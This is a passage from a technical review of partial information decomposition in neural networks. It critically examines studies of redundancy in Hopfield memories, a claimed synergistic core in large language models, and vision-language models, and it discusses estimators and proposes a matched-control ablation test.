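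Networks with 100 hidden neurons trained towards this goal reached 92.8 per cent accuracy on MNIST. An automated search over the weights of all 18 atoms and the unexplained entropy raised accuracy to 94.9 per cent, about the same as standard training by backpropagation. With 2,000 neurons, the networks reached 97.5 per cent, against 98.0 per cent for backpropagation. When Schneider and colleagues set the goal's weights to zero one at a time, they found that only four were critical.

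The single-atom result is better evidence about what the atoms mean, because the researchers predicted which atom would be useful. The search shows that a combination of atoms can work, but because it had 19 adjustable weights, its success is weaker evidence about any one atom. The best weights also depended on the task. For colour photographs, the search gave more weight to information that neurons share with their neighbours.

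### Redundancy as a rule for memory

*Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s as stable states, ideally so that it can recover a pattern from a damaged version. Its memory capacity is the largest number of patterns it can store divided by its number of neurons. The classical Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that have the same value in a pattern, reaches a capacity of about 0.14.

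During training, each neuron received recurrent input from the other neurons and the correct value for its place in the pattern. The goal was G = R, where R is the redundant information the two inputs carry about the neuron's output. During testing, the network ran on recurrent input alone. It could store 1.59 patterns per neuron, or 159 patterns in a network of 100 neurons, compared with about 14 under the Hebbian rule. The theoretical maximum is 2 patterns per neuron.

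The researchers also tried goals that require no redundancy measure. In the table, U₁ is the unique information in the recurrent input and U₂ is the unique information in the correct value.

| Training rule or goal | PID terms | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | None | 0.14 |
| Redundancy | R | 1.59 |
| Information about the output in the correct value | R + U₂ | 1.62 |
| Information about the output in both inputs together | R + U₁ + U₂ + S | 0.85 |
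| Information about the output in the recurrent input | R + U₁ | Stored no patterns |
| Redundancy minus synergy | R − S | Stored no patterns |
| Best weighted combination found | All atoms and unexplained entropy | 1.70 |

Using ordinary mutual information with the correct value as the goal worked at least as well as using redundancy, so PID was not necessary for the high capacity. Blümel and colleagues argue that this goal works only because it increases redundancy. When they exceeded the network's capacity, the mutual information stayed high while redundancy and recall fell. This is a fair argument for using redundancy to describe successful recall, but a designer could have obtained the same memory with the simpler goal.

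The link between redundancy and recall also follows partly from the equations of the decomposition. If recall is perfect, the recurrent input determines the neuron's output, and the output matches the correct value. Each input then carries 1 bit about the output, and together they still carry only 1 bit. If no atom can be negative, the only solution is 1 bit of redundancy, with every other atom zero. Blümel and colleagues found high redundancy in Hebbian networks below their capacity under all of I_sx, BROJA, I_min, I_pm and MMI. The agreement among these measures is weak evidence because successful recall largely guarantees it.

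Unlike this analysis, the training experiment shows that increasing redundancy is enough to produce a good memory. A failed goal would be harder to interpret. Networks trained to maximize redundancy minus synergy stored nothing, even though that quantity also reaches its maximum of 1 bit at perfect recall. Whether training succeeds therefore depends on the path to the solution as well as on the solution itself.

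Training details also affect capacity. The preprint *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) reports that Makkeh and colleagues' earlier version had a capacity of only 0.35, although it was also trained mainly to maximise redundancy. Most of the improvement came from a different testing procedure, a fixed and stronger signal for the correct value, and a better optimisation method.

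The figure of 1.59 also overstates the network's useful capacity. The capacity test starts the network in a stored pattern and checks whether it stays close to that pattern. When Blümel and colleagues started the network from damaged patterns instead, its ability to repair them almost disappeared above a load of about 0.8 under every training method they compared. Between 0.8 and 1.59, the network holds the patterns but can barely correct errors in them, and correcting errors is the main purpose of an associative memory.

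These experiments support the interpretation of redundancy much more than that of synergy. In the Hopfield networks, adding synergy to the redundancy goal lowered capacity, and one of the two best combinations strongly penalised synergy. Schneider and colleagues' best goal for MNIST also penalised some forms of synergy. Neither study trained neurons to increase synergy on a task that needs it, such as XOR, which would be the corresponding test of Proca and colleagues' claims. The training studies and the work on representational complexity also come from overlapping teams in Göttingen and rely mainly on I_sx, so the results have yet to be tested by other groups or with other measures.

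## A synergistic core in large language models

In January 2026, Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues looked for a synergistic core in large language models, using the method that had identified one in the brain. They report in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* that units in a model's middle layers rank high in synergy relative to redundancy, while those in its early and late layers rank low. They compare the middle layers to the brain's association areas, and the outer layers to its sensory and motor areas. Three of the researchers, Fernando Rosas, Andrea Luppi and Pedro Mediano, also worked on the brain study.

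### From text to time series

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP with a set of smaller expert modules, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

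Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. The prompts included requests for a grammar correction, simple arithmetic, a poem about a desert journey and a letter of apology. Each model generated a 100-token reply to every prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector, so every head yielded 100 numbers per reply. They measured heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and expert modules in DeepSeek V2 Lite.

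The length measures how strongly a head responds but not what it contributes, so two heads could have identical series while adding completely different information. The researchers acknowledge this simplification. The paper also does not explain what value an expert gets for a token that the router sends elsewhere. If the value is zero, an expert's series may mostly record the router's choices.

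The researchers treated heads like brain regions and each new token as a time step. As in the brain study, they applied ΦID to every pair of heads and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

The study's methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Christoph Riedl and Fernando Rosas state in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the study used MMI. Both measures assign synergy to the two-bit copy, so the study shares the brain study's main weakness whichever one it used.

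### Middle layers rank highest

In every model family, the average rank was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end. The researchers rescaled each model's ranks to run from 0 to 1 to compare models of different sizes. Rescaling shows whether the curves have the same shape but hides how large the underlying differences are. The paper describes the middle layers as "dominated by" synergistic processing, but a difference in ranks cannot establish this. In the brain study, for example, even a low-ranking region could have far more synergy than redundancy.

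To test whether the architecture alone produces the pattern, the researchers analysed versions of one model, Pythia-1B, saved at different stages of training. The inverted U was absent from the earliest versions, then appeared gradually and stabilised. The claim that untrained networks lack a synergistic core depends on this single model.

An untrained model also writes very different text from a trained one. If each version generated its own replies, as in the main analysis, both the network and the tokens it processed changed between versions. Giving every version the same text would separate these effects. The result is still good evidence that the architecture alone is not sufficient to produce the core. The researchers suggest that the core may be a marker of "learned competence or intelligence", but training changes so much about how heads respond that many other statistics would probably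 change in the same way.

They also treated the synergy and redundancy values as connection strengths in two networks. As in the brain, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and the redundancy network was more modular. Stronger connections alone could again explain the higher efficiency.

### Disabling and retraining the core

The researchers then switched off heads or experts in four models, starting with those that ranked highest in synergy. They measured the change in each model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over all tokens. The original and altered models both processed text that the original had written, so one changed word could not alter everything after it. Switching off units in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than switching them off in random order, which the researchers tried five times.

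A second experiment used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The researchers added random noise to the weights of selected heads or experts. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the 25 per cent with the highest synergy ranks, less when it affected random units, and least when it affected the most redundant ones. The paper shows both effects only in graphs, without exact values, so the order of the conditions is clearer than the sizes of the effects.

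The researchers also tested whether training the core improves a model more than training other heads. They updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They trained the model either by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives rewards for its answers, or by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked solutions. They ran each condition five times and tested the resulting models on the MATH benchmark.

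| Heads compared | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic half against random half | Synergistic half better, Hedges' g about 1.4 | No significant difference |
| Synergistic half against redundant half | Synergistic half better, Hedges' g about 5.0 | No significant difference |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the runs. With five runs per condition, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the advantage over random heads is only just significant. A g of 5.0 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still correspond to a small gain in accuracy if repeated runs gave nearly the same score.

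Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the contrast to supervised fine-tuning encouraging memorisation and reinforcement learning encouraging generalisation. But the two methods also used different data, OpenMathInstruct-2 for supervised fine-tuning and MATH's own training problems for reinforcement learning. A significant result under one method and a non-significant result under the other also does not show that their effects differ. Riedl and Rosas go further and suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning "to unlock" them, but one small model and two datasets seem too little evidence for that.

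### An audit of the study

The neuroscience studies provide checks to apply here. "Not reported" in the table means the paper does not describe the check, though the researchers may have carried it out.

| Check | What the paper describes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for limited sampling | Replies of 100 tokens, with no correction | Not reported |
| Second redundancy measure | One measure | Not reported |
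| Matched null model | Early versions of one model, but no artificial series | Not reported |
| Dependence between successive tokens | A delay of one token, with no adjustment | Not reported |
| Ablation controls with the same number of units | Random and redundant sets of equal size | Met |
| Ablation controls from the same layers | Random units from the whole model | Not met |
| Ablation controls with the same output size | No matching | Not reported |

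The missing null model is the most serious gap. Under MMI, persistence alone can create synergy between heads, as it can between brain regions. Suppose two heads are independent, and the length of each one's output vector is Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8 from one token to the next. The pair then has 1.47 bits of synergy, compared with 0.14 bits if the correlation is 0.3. A head could therefore rank high in synergy just because the length of its output changes slowly.

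This could produce the inverted U without any cooperation between heads. Earlier work that the researchers cite suggests that the first layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers select the next token. Both jobs depend on the particular token, so output lengths in those layers may change abruptly from one token to the next. Heads in the middle layers may respond to the topic or problem, which changes more slowly. Training would produce this difference too. If association areas in the brain also change more slowly than sensory areas, the resemblance between brains and language models could come partly from the formula.

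Ranking the heads by their token-to-token correlation alone, which doesn't require PID, would test this explanation. A stricter test would use a null model that preserves persistence and correlations but contains no influence of one head on another. Neither this study nor the brain study had such a null model. NuMIT alone would not be enough, because it doesn't match persistence.

The effect of limited sampling is harder to judge. If the researchers decomposed each reply separately, every estimate used 99 steps, and the expected bias in the total information would be about 4 / (2 × 99) = 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits. The bias is larger if neighbouring tokens are alike, and averaging over 60 prompts does not remove it. A bias of 0.03 bits would hardly affect pairs with 1.47 bits of synergy but would matter for pairs with 0.14 bits, and the paper does not state typical synergy values.

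The damage from ablating high-ranking heads may be due to their position and not their synergy, because these heads are concentrated in the middle layers. Removing many heads from a few neighbouring layers can also disable those layers almost completely, while random removal leaves most heads in each layer working.

Two observations count against this explanation. The redundant heads are also concentrated, in the early and late layers, yet disturbing them did the least harm. Several studies the researchers cite also found that models can lose middle layers with little effect on many tasks. Comparing high- and low-ranking heads from the same layer, with similar output lengths, would show whether the explanation is correct.

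### A second group finds the same pattern

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) repeated much of the analysis. They recorded the same output lengths and also used ΦID with MMI. They replaced the 60 prompts with ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and let the models write up to 2,048 tokens. They also subtracted redundancy from synergy directly instead of subtracting their ranks.

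Heads in the middle layers again scored highest in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. In the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the scores peaked between the first layers and the middle. When the researchers analysed MLP blocks instead of heads, the scores rose gradually towards the later middle layers, so the pattern depends on which parts of the model they analyse.

In Gemma 3 12B, as before, accuracy on GSM8K fell most when the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They left the first and last layers intact, so damage to those layers does not explain the results. They did not match the heads by layer within the rest of the model.

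Another experiment, which doesn't depend on ΦID, supports the idea that middle layers represent abstract relationships. The researchers wrote short sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a simple classifier on one set of words to recognise the rule from what a layer adds to the model's internal state, then tested it on the other set. The classifier did best in the middle layers, where it was also harder to tell which word the model had just processed. But the test covers whole layers, so it does not show that the heads with the most synergy represent the rule.

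Zhang and colleagues thus confirm that the pattern does not depend on the original prompts or on one laboratory. Because they used the same measure and the same summary of each head, slowly changing outputs could also explain their results. They make no claim about brains and describe their use of the method as purely computational.

### Reasoning steps and images

Other researchers have used PID to study information about a model's answer, which makes the atoms easier to interpret than information about a pair of heads' own future. In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) look for repetition in written reasoning. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) compare 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Wu, Zhang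 and Zhou (2026) follow two such models layer by layer in *How Vision Becomes Language*.

| | Halder and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | March 2026 | February 2026 |
| Sources | The current reasoning step and all earlier steps | The image and the text, as the model first encodes them | The states of image tokens and of question tokens at each layer |
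| Target | The final answer | The model's choice from a list of answers | The model's score for the correct answer |
| Estimator | BROJA on ten clusters | A neural-network approximation to BROJA | Gaussian formulas with I_min |
| Main number | 61.91% accuracy in detecting redundant steps | Rank correlation of about 0.75 between synergy and accuracy on two of four benchmarks | About 82% of the final layer's information unique to the question tokens |

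Halder and colleagues needed many examples of the same chain of reasoning, so they had another language model rewrite each problem up to 50 times with different numbers. They converted each step into a vector with a separate text-encoding model and sorted the vectors into ten clusters. They count a step as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier steps clearly exceeds both its unique information and its synergy with them. The method therefore analyses the written text, not the internal workings of the model that wrote it.

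Its accuracy of 61.91 per cent is modest, but two simpler methods did worse: similarity between the vectors (51.60 per cent) and a measure based on ordinary information gain (48.38 per cent). A more basic problem is that 50 samples are far too few. With ten clusters per variable, the rule Lorenz and colleagues derived for discrete data requires 4 × 10 × 10² = 4,000 samples, even with a bias correction.

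A check on 1,000 generated variants of one problem is consistent with this concern. When the researchers doubled the number of clusters to 20, synergy rose by 60 to 184 per cent, depending on the step, while redundancy rose by only 7 to 39 per cent. This imbalance could arise because finer clusters capture more real information, but limited data would also produce it. If synergy is inflated, steps look less repetitive than they are, so the method may miss some repetition.

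Xiu and colleagues found that models with more synergy between image and text were more accurate on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the image. The correlations were much weaker on a second hallucination test, Reefknot (0.36), and on medical questions (0.43). The older net measure, synergy minus redundancy, had correlations with accuracy of 0.76 on MMBench and 0.70 on POPE, about as strong as those for synergy itself. Redundancy was small in these models, so the decomposition added little to this result.

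Xiu and colleagues also removed the images and measured how much accuracy fell. The fall correlated with synergy at 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This intervention is useful, but more accurate models also have more accuracy to lose. They describe PID as correlational and do not claim to have identified a mechanism.

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, the information unique to the image tokens peaked in the first layers of two LLaVA models and then declined. The information unique to the question tokens rose sharply from about layer 19 of 32. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models translate visual evidence into language instead of fusing the two. The abstract puts synergy below 2 per cent, but the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5 range from 2.5 to 11 per cent at the final layer, depending on question type.

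The absolute values are also hard to believe. The average total for LLaVA-1.5 is 22 bits. If the target is a discrete answer, as one part of the paper describes it, this would require more than four million possible answers. If it is a single Gaussian score, the image and question tokens would have to leave less than a trillionth of its variance unexplained. Such a close fit usually means the data have too many dimensions for the number of samples. The researchers advise caution about the absolute values and trust the patterns more. But the 82 per cent share would also change if the information from one source were overestimated more than the information from the other.

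Wu and colleagues tested their account by blocking attention between the image and question tokens in LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that this would increase synergy, total information and the information unique to the image, and all three rose for two of the six types of question. For questions about spatial relations, the unique image information rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits and synergy from 0.85 to 1.07 bits. Results for the other four types did not match all the predictions, which the researchers attribute to differences between the tasks.

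The two vision-language studies appear to conflict over LLaVA-1.5. Xiu and colleagues found that synergy spikes at the final layer, while Wu and colleagues found little synergy there. Both could be right, because the studies decomposed information from different sources. Xiu and colleagues always used the original image and text, and a model usually needs both to answer a question. Wu and colleagues used the token states at each layer. By the last layer, the question tokens contain information from the image, which the decomposition then counts as unique to language. The studies also used different benchmarks and estimators, so this explanation needs a direct test.

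They agree that little information remains unique to the image by the end, and that information unique to language grows in the later layers. Xiu and colleagues also found that synergy in LLaVA-1.5 stayed low during the first stage of training and rose during the second, when the model learned to follow instructions about images. This resembles the gradual appearance of the synergistic core in Pythia. But Xiu and colleagues measured synergy between an image and a text, while the Pythia result concerns synergy between the output lengths of two heads, so neither result confirms the other.

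### Does emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas make the general case for such studies in their October 2026 paper. AI researchers often use "synergy" and "emergence" without defining them, whether for cooperation between attention heads, the advantages of teams of AI agents or people working with AI. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. Anyone who claims emergence must then specify the parts, the outcome and the measure, and data can contradict the claim.

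One of their tests asks whether a feature V of the whole system predicts its own future better than the individual parts do:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

Here V′ is the feature's later value, and the sum runs over the parts. For two random bits whose parity is preserved from one time step to the next, Ψ is 1 bit if V is the parity, because the current parity determines the later parity and neither bit alone predicts it. The test requires no redundancy measure. Riedl and Rosas note that a negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts information shared by several parts more than once.

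Riedl applied this approach to groups of ten language-model agents. The agents in each group proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and they learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). Successful groups seem to need both a shared aim and different roles, which a single "teamwork" score could miss.

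Another of their tests, which looks for any synergy between two parts about their joint future, is much too easy to pass. Two unrelated coins that never move would pass it under MMI but not under BROJA. Riedl repeated the agent experiment with I_min, but the coins would pass under that measure too. The experiment also included a null model for signals that predict their own future, which is better protection against such false positives.

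Riedl and Rosas acknowledge most of these limits. They write that MMI may not be appropriate outside Gaussian systems. They also note that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables, so the results for language models concern only pairs of units. They add that the theory does not determine which parts, target or timescale to choose. Their guidelines call for bias correction, a suitable null model and a second measure that could give a different result. They also recommend testing the method on simple systems, including one on which MMI and BROJA differ.

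The paper on the synergistic core describes none of these checks. Riedl and Rosas still use that paper as their first worked example and call the core "causally necessary" for abilities that depend on integration. Rosas co-wrote both papers.

Even a perfect estimate of synergy would not identify the mechanism behind it. Two heads can have synergy because a later part of the model combines their outputs, because both respond to the same earlier token, or because their effects add together. The guidelines warn that high-order behaviour does not imply a high-order mechanism. By contrast, researchers who trace circuits can describe what a component does. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

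Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues present synergy as a complement to this work, one that could direct researchers to the parts of a model worth examining. The aim is reasonable, but synergy would have to identify important heads more reliably than simpler guides such as output length, persistence or layer, and they do not report such a comparison.

The ablations by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues show that high-ranking heads matter, but not that the synergy between them does. To test that, researchers could remove two heads separately and then together. If the heads work independently, removing both should do roughly as much damage as the two separate removals combined. If one step requires both heads, removing either one should do most of the damage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads cumulatively in ranked order and disturbed them in large groups, so their results cannot distinguish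 between these possibilities.

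## Which analysis practices carry over to artificial networks, and which do not

Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than the brain. Switching off two attention heads, separately and then together, takes only a few extra runs of a language model. The same experiment in a slice of cortex would mean silencing two chosen neurons among thousands without disturbing the others. But artificial networks usually lack the noise that keeps information finite in the brain, and it is less obvious which of their parts to treat as sources. Some practices from neuroscience therefore work unchanged in artificial networks, while others need adapting or serve no purpose.

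### Information without noise

A cortical neuron responds somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same stimulus, which limits how much information its response carries about the stimulus. A trained artificial network, by contrast, normally produces exactly the same activations every time it processes the same input.

If an artificial neuron's activation depends continuously on its input and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the mutual information between them is infinite, because reading the activation to more decimal places always reveals more about the input. Sorting the activations into equal bins gives a finite value that depends only on the number of bins. With 10 bins it is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and with 1,000 bins it is 9.97 bits.

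The problem remains with a finite set of inputs. If the input is one of 1,000 equally likely images, each image will almost certainly produce a different activation, even if the differences are tiny, so the exact activation identifies the image. The neuron then carries 9.97 bits about the input and as much information about the label as the image itself does, both before and after training.

An exact decomposition would be pointless for a layer in which each neuron's activation identifies the input image. Any two neurons would each carry complete information about the label, and together they would carry no more. The PID equations then make all of that information redundant, as long as no atom is negative. Any synergy that researchers find in the layer therefore depends on whatever step made the activations less precise.

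A dispute in 2018 and 2019 concerned this problem. Naftali Tishby, co-author of the 1999 study of monkeys, and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv had argued from binned activations that, during training, layers first gain information about the input and then discard much of it. Critics replied that the true information is either infinite or constant, as Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recount in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, the preprint of their work on representational complexity.

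Suppose a neuron's activations all lie between 0 and 0.1, so they share one bin of width 0.1. If training makes them ten times larger, they can fill ten bins, and the binned information rises from 0 to as much as 3.32 bits. Multiplying by ten adds no information, so the rise shows only that the activations have spread out. The disputed plots may still help measure how tightly activations cluster.

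Ehrlich and colleagues' rounding avoids the problem because the next layer receives only the rounded values. The information is then a real property of the network, and a later layer cannot have more information about the label than an earlier one. With eight levels per neuron, their small networks still recognised 95.1 per cent of new handwritten digits on average. Rounding an existing language model this coarsely would probably change its behaviour. Language models already store activations with limited precision, but a 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values, often enough to identify an input.

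Another remedy is to add random noise to every activation, as Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues did in 2019. For a normally distributed activation with a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 limits the information to 3.33 bits, and noise of 0.01 limits it to 6.64 bits. If the network also runs with this noise, the information values describe how the noisy network works, but if the analyst adds it only to the recorded activations, it blurs the data much as binning does.

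Noise can also be added to the target. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2024) analyses a target that is the sum of two independent sources with bell-shaped distributions, plus noise of 0.01. The sources carry 7.14 bits about the target, including 6.50 bits of synergy. As in Liardi and colleagues' averaging example, reducing the noise would increase the synergy without limit. Adding noise to the target also doesn't help when each source already identifies the input, because all the information remains redundant.

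Neuroscientists measure the noise in their recordings, but people who study artificial networks usually have to choose how much noise or rounding to apply, so they should report results at several levels. A difference between two layers that holds at every level is worth interpreting, but a single value in bits mostly reflects the chosen level.

### Cheap samples, many dimensions

Researchers can collect far more data from a language model than from an animal, which can complete only a limited number of trials. With a small network, they can sometimes avoid sampling error entirely. Ehrlich and colleagues decomposed the information in the complete training set of digits, so their results have no sampling error as a description of that set. Researchers cannot do this for all the text a language model might encounter.

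The sampling rules from Lorenz and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many samples are needed. Suppose the target is one of 50 possible next words, and each of two sources has 4 bins. The discrete rule requires 4 × 50 × 4² = 3,200 samples, an average of four for each combination of values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens as the target, it requires 3.2 million. Even that may be too few, because rare tokens would rarely appear.

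Many language models represent each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. If both sources and the target are lists of this length, the Gaussian rule requires 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 samples. This figure is an extrapolation, because the main Gaussian simulations by Lorenz and colleagues used only 20 dimensions per variable. Sheelo and colleagues ran their formula with 1,000 dimensions per variable, but they supplied the true covariance matrices, so they tested speed but not sampling error.

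Sheelo and colleagues also point out that the ordinary calculation fails unless the number of samples exceeds the combined dimensions of the target and the larger source, which total 8,192 in this example. With too few samples, an analyst has to reduce the number of dimensions or regularise the covariance matrix. Meeting the minimum makes the calculation possible, but the result may still be badly biased.

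All these budgets are for independent samples, but tokens from one text are not independent. Neighbouring tokens usually concern the same topic, and the model calculates each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. If two unrelated signals each have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, 1,000 tokens give an estimate of the correlation between the signals that is only about as precise as one from 220 independent samples. One text is also a poor guide to how the model processes others. For example, 1,000 tokens from a letter of apology reveal little about how the model does arithmetic.

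The simplest way to get independent samples is to take one token from each of several thousand texts. Few neuroscientists could collect data this way, but it is practical with a language model. Analyses of change over time, such as ΦID, need consecutive tokens, so researchers can instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts, which avoids treating tokens from the same text as independent.

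Decomposing a whole layer is harder still, because even twenty on-off neurons have more than a million joint patterns. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Lynn, 2026) makes the joint information of large populations easier to estimate by assuming that neurons respond independently once the stimulus is fixed. That may be reasonable for some recordings, but it can remove the synergy that PID is meant to find. For example, treating the inputs of an XOR gate as independent once the output is fixed would reduce their joint information from 1 bit to zero.

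### Estimators for continuous activations

Binning discards detail, so several groups have developed estimators that use the activations directly. Gaussian formulas are the fastest. Sheelo and colleagues' formula covers two sources, while *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives formulas for any number of sources. These formulas can fit artificial neurons poorly, because many neurons output values at or near zero for most inputs and large values for a few.

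*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) handles non-Gaussian data by training invertible functions that reshape each variable until every source has an approximately Gaussian relationship with the target. It then computes the decomposition with a Gaussian version of BROJA. Invertible functions lose no information, so the decomposition would be exact if the reshaped data were perfectly Gaussian. In practice, its accuracy depends on how well the functions fit.

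Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (*Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, 2021) estimate BROJA without assuming Gaussian data, but only for one-dimensional variables. They applied their method to two simple model neurons with 3,000 samples each. They could check the estimates against exact answers only for Gaussian data, where the agreement was excellent. If the search stops before it reaches the minimum, the estimate of unique information is too high, which makes the estimates of both redundancy and synergy too low.

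The 2024 estimator by Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues estimates the redundancy measure I_sx from the distances between neighbouring samples, and it works with more than two sources. It converged slowly when the target was a copy or a sum of the sources. A demonstration on a simulated energy system used 100,000 samples. Even with unlimited data, the redundancy depends on how the analyst scales one source relative to the other. Using the same scale seems reasonable for two neurons in one layer, but there is no obvious common scale for a neuron and an attention head.

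Moving from discrete to continuous data can change the decomposition even when the system looks the same. For the two-bit copy, I_sx gives each source 0.585 bits of unique information. In the continuous version, which copies two independent bell-shaped variables, Ehrlich and colleagues find that the unique information vanishes, with 6.64 bits of redundancy and 6.64 bits of synergy. Results from a network with rounded activations therefore may not hold for a network without rounding.

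Many classifiers combine a discrete label with continuous activations, and most earlier measures are unsuitable for this case. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous* (2024) provides for it. When the data have many dimensions, another option is to train neural networks to estimate mutual information. Abdelaleem (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, finds that these networks can be reliable if the relationship between the variables involves only a few underlying dimensions. Analysts rarely know in advance how simple the relationship is, so it helps that the method flags estimates that are likely to be unreliable. It estimates only ordinary mutual information, so the analyst still has to choose a redundancy measure.

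### What full access makes unnecessary

The culture studies had to infer which neurons were connected, and Novelli and Lizier showed that pairwise transfer entropy can do this badly. In an artificial network, the weights specify every connection, so inferring links would replace known facts with estimates. Artificial networks are still useful for testing inference methods meant for the brain. Pakman and colleagues, for example, used their estimator to recover the connectivity of a simulated network whose wiring they knew.

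Nearly every neuron in a layer may connect to nearly every neuron in the next, so the weights do not show which connections matter for a particular answer. Circuit tracing estimates which ones do by working backwards from an output to the components that contributed to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly.

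Researchers can also rule out hidden common inputs in artificial networks, which was impossible in the cultures because most neurons went unrecorded. Even with every activation recorded, an analysis that considers only two heads at a time could miss an earlier layer that drives both the heads and the target. Activation patching tests for this by replacing one head's output with its output from another text, then running the rest of the model. If a common input explains the whole relationship, changing the head alone will not affect the target.

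*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) builds intervention into the decomposition. The analyst sets the sources to independent values, each drawn uniformly from its range, and measures how the target responds. This prevents correlations between inputs from altering the synergy, as happened in Wibral and colleagues' AND gate example. But some of the imposed combinations may never occur when the network runs normally, and simple addition still produces synergy, as it did in Barrett's linear examples.

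Studies that use interventions still need careful statistics. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found brain activity that appeared to predict those situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes similar cases, in which interpretability methods, including causal ones, yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

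Searches for synergistic pairs are especially vulnerable to false positives, because a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and about 500 of them would pass a test at p < 0.001 by chance. Researchers should correct for the number of pairs and apply the same analysis to an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing each explanation against an explicit alternative. For a synergistic pair, the alternative might be that both heads just respond to the same earlier token.

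### A test of synergy with matched controls

Suppose a researcher claims that two heads, A and B, combine information that the model needs for its answer. Let D be the increase in the model's loss, in bits, after an intervention. The quantity of interest is how far the damage from removing both heads differs from the sum of the separate damages:

J = D(both) − D(A) − D(B)

If the rest of the model makes the best possible use of whatever information remains, J is determined by the PID atoms. Losing A costs its unique information and the synergy, and losing B costs B's unique information and the synergy. Losing both costs all four atoms. Subtracting gives

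J = R − S

The table shows what J would be in four idealised cases.

| How the heads contribute | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies a different bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The answer is the XOR of the two heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both supply the same bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both supply a shared bit, and the answer also includes an XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

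A test could proceed as follows:

1. On one set of texts, estimate how much information each head and each pair carries about the correct answer, correct the estimates for bias, and choose the pairs with the highest net synergy, S − R.
2. Match each chosen pair with a control pair from the same layers. The control heads should have similar output lengths and persistence and do similar damage when removed singly, but the pair's net synergy should be close to zero.
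3. On new texts, patch A, B and then both with their outputs from unrelated texts, and record the loss each time.
4. Compare J between the chosen pairs and their controls, treating whole texts as the samples. Repeat the comparison in separately trained models if possible.
5. Repeat the selection after shuffling the correct answers among the texts. The pairs chosen this way should behave like the controls.

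Each synergistic pair is matched to its control pair on the damage from removing each head alone. Removing both heads should then do less damage in the synergistic pair than in the control pair, because removing either synergistic head alone already prevents the step that needs both. Ablation studies usually test for the opposite, greater damage from removing units that are more synergistic.

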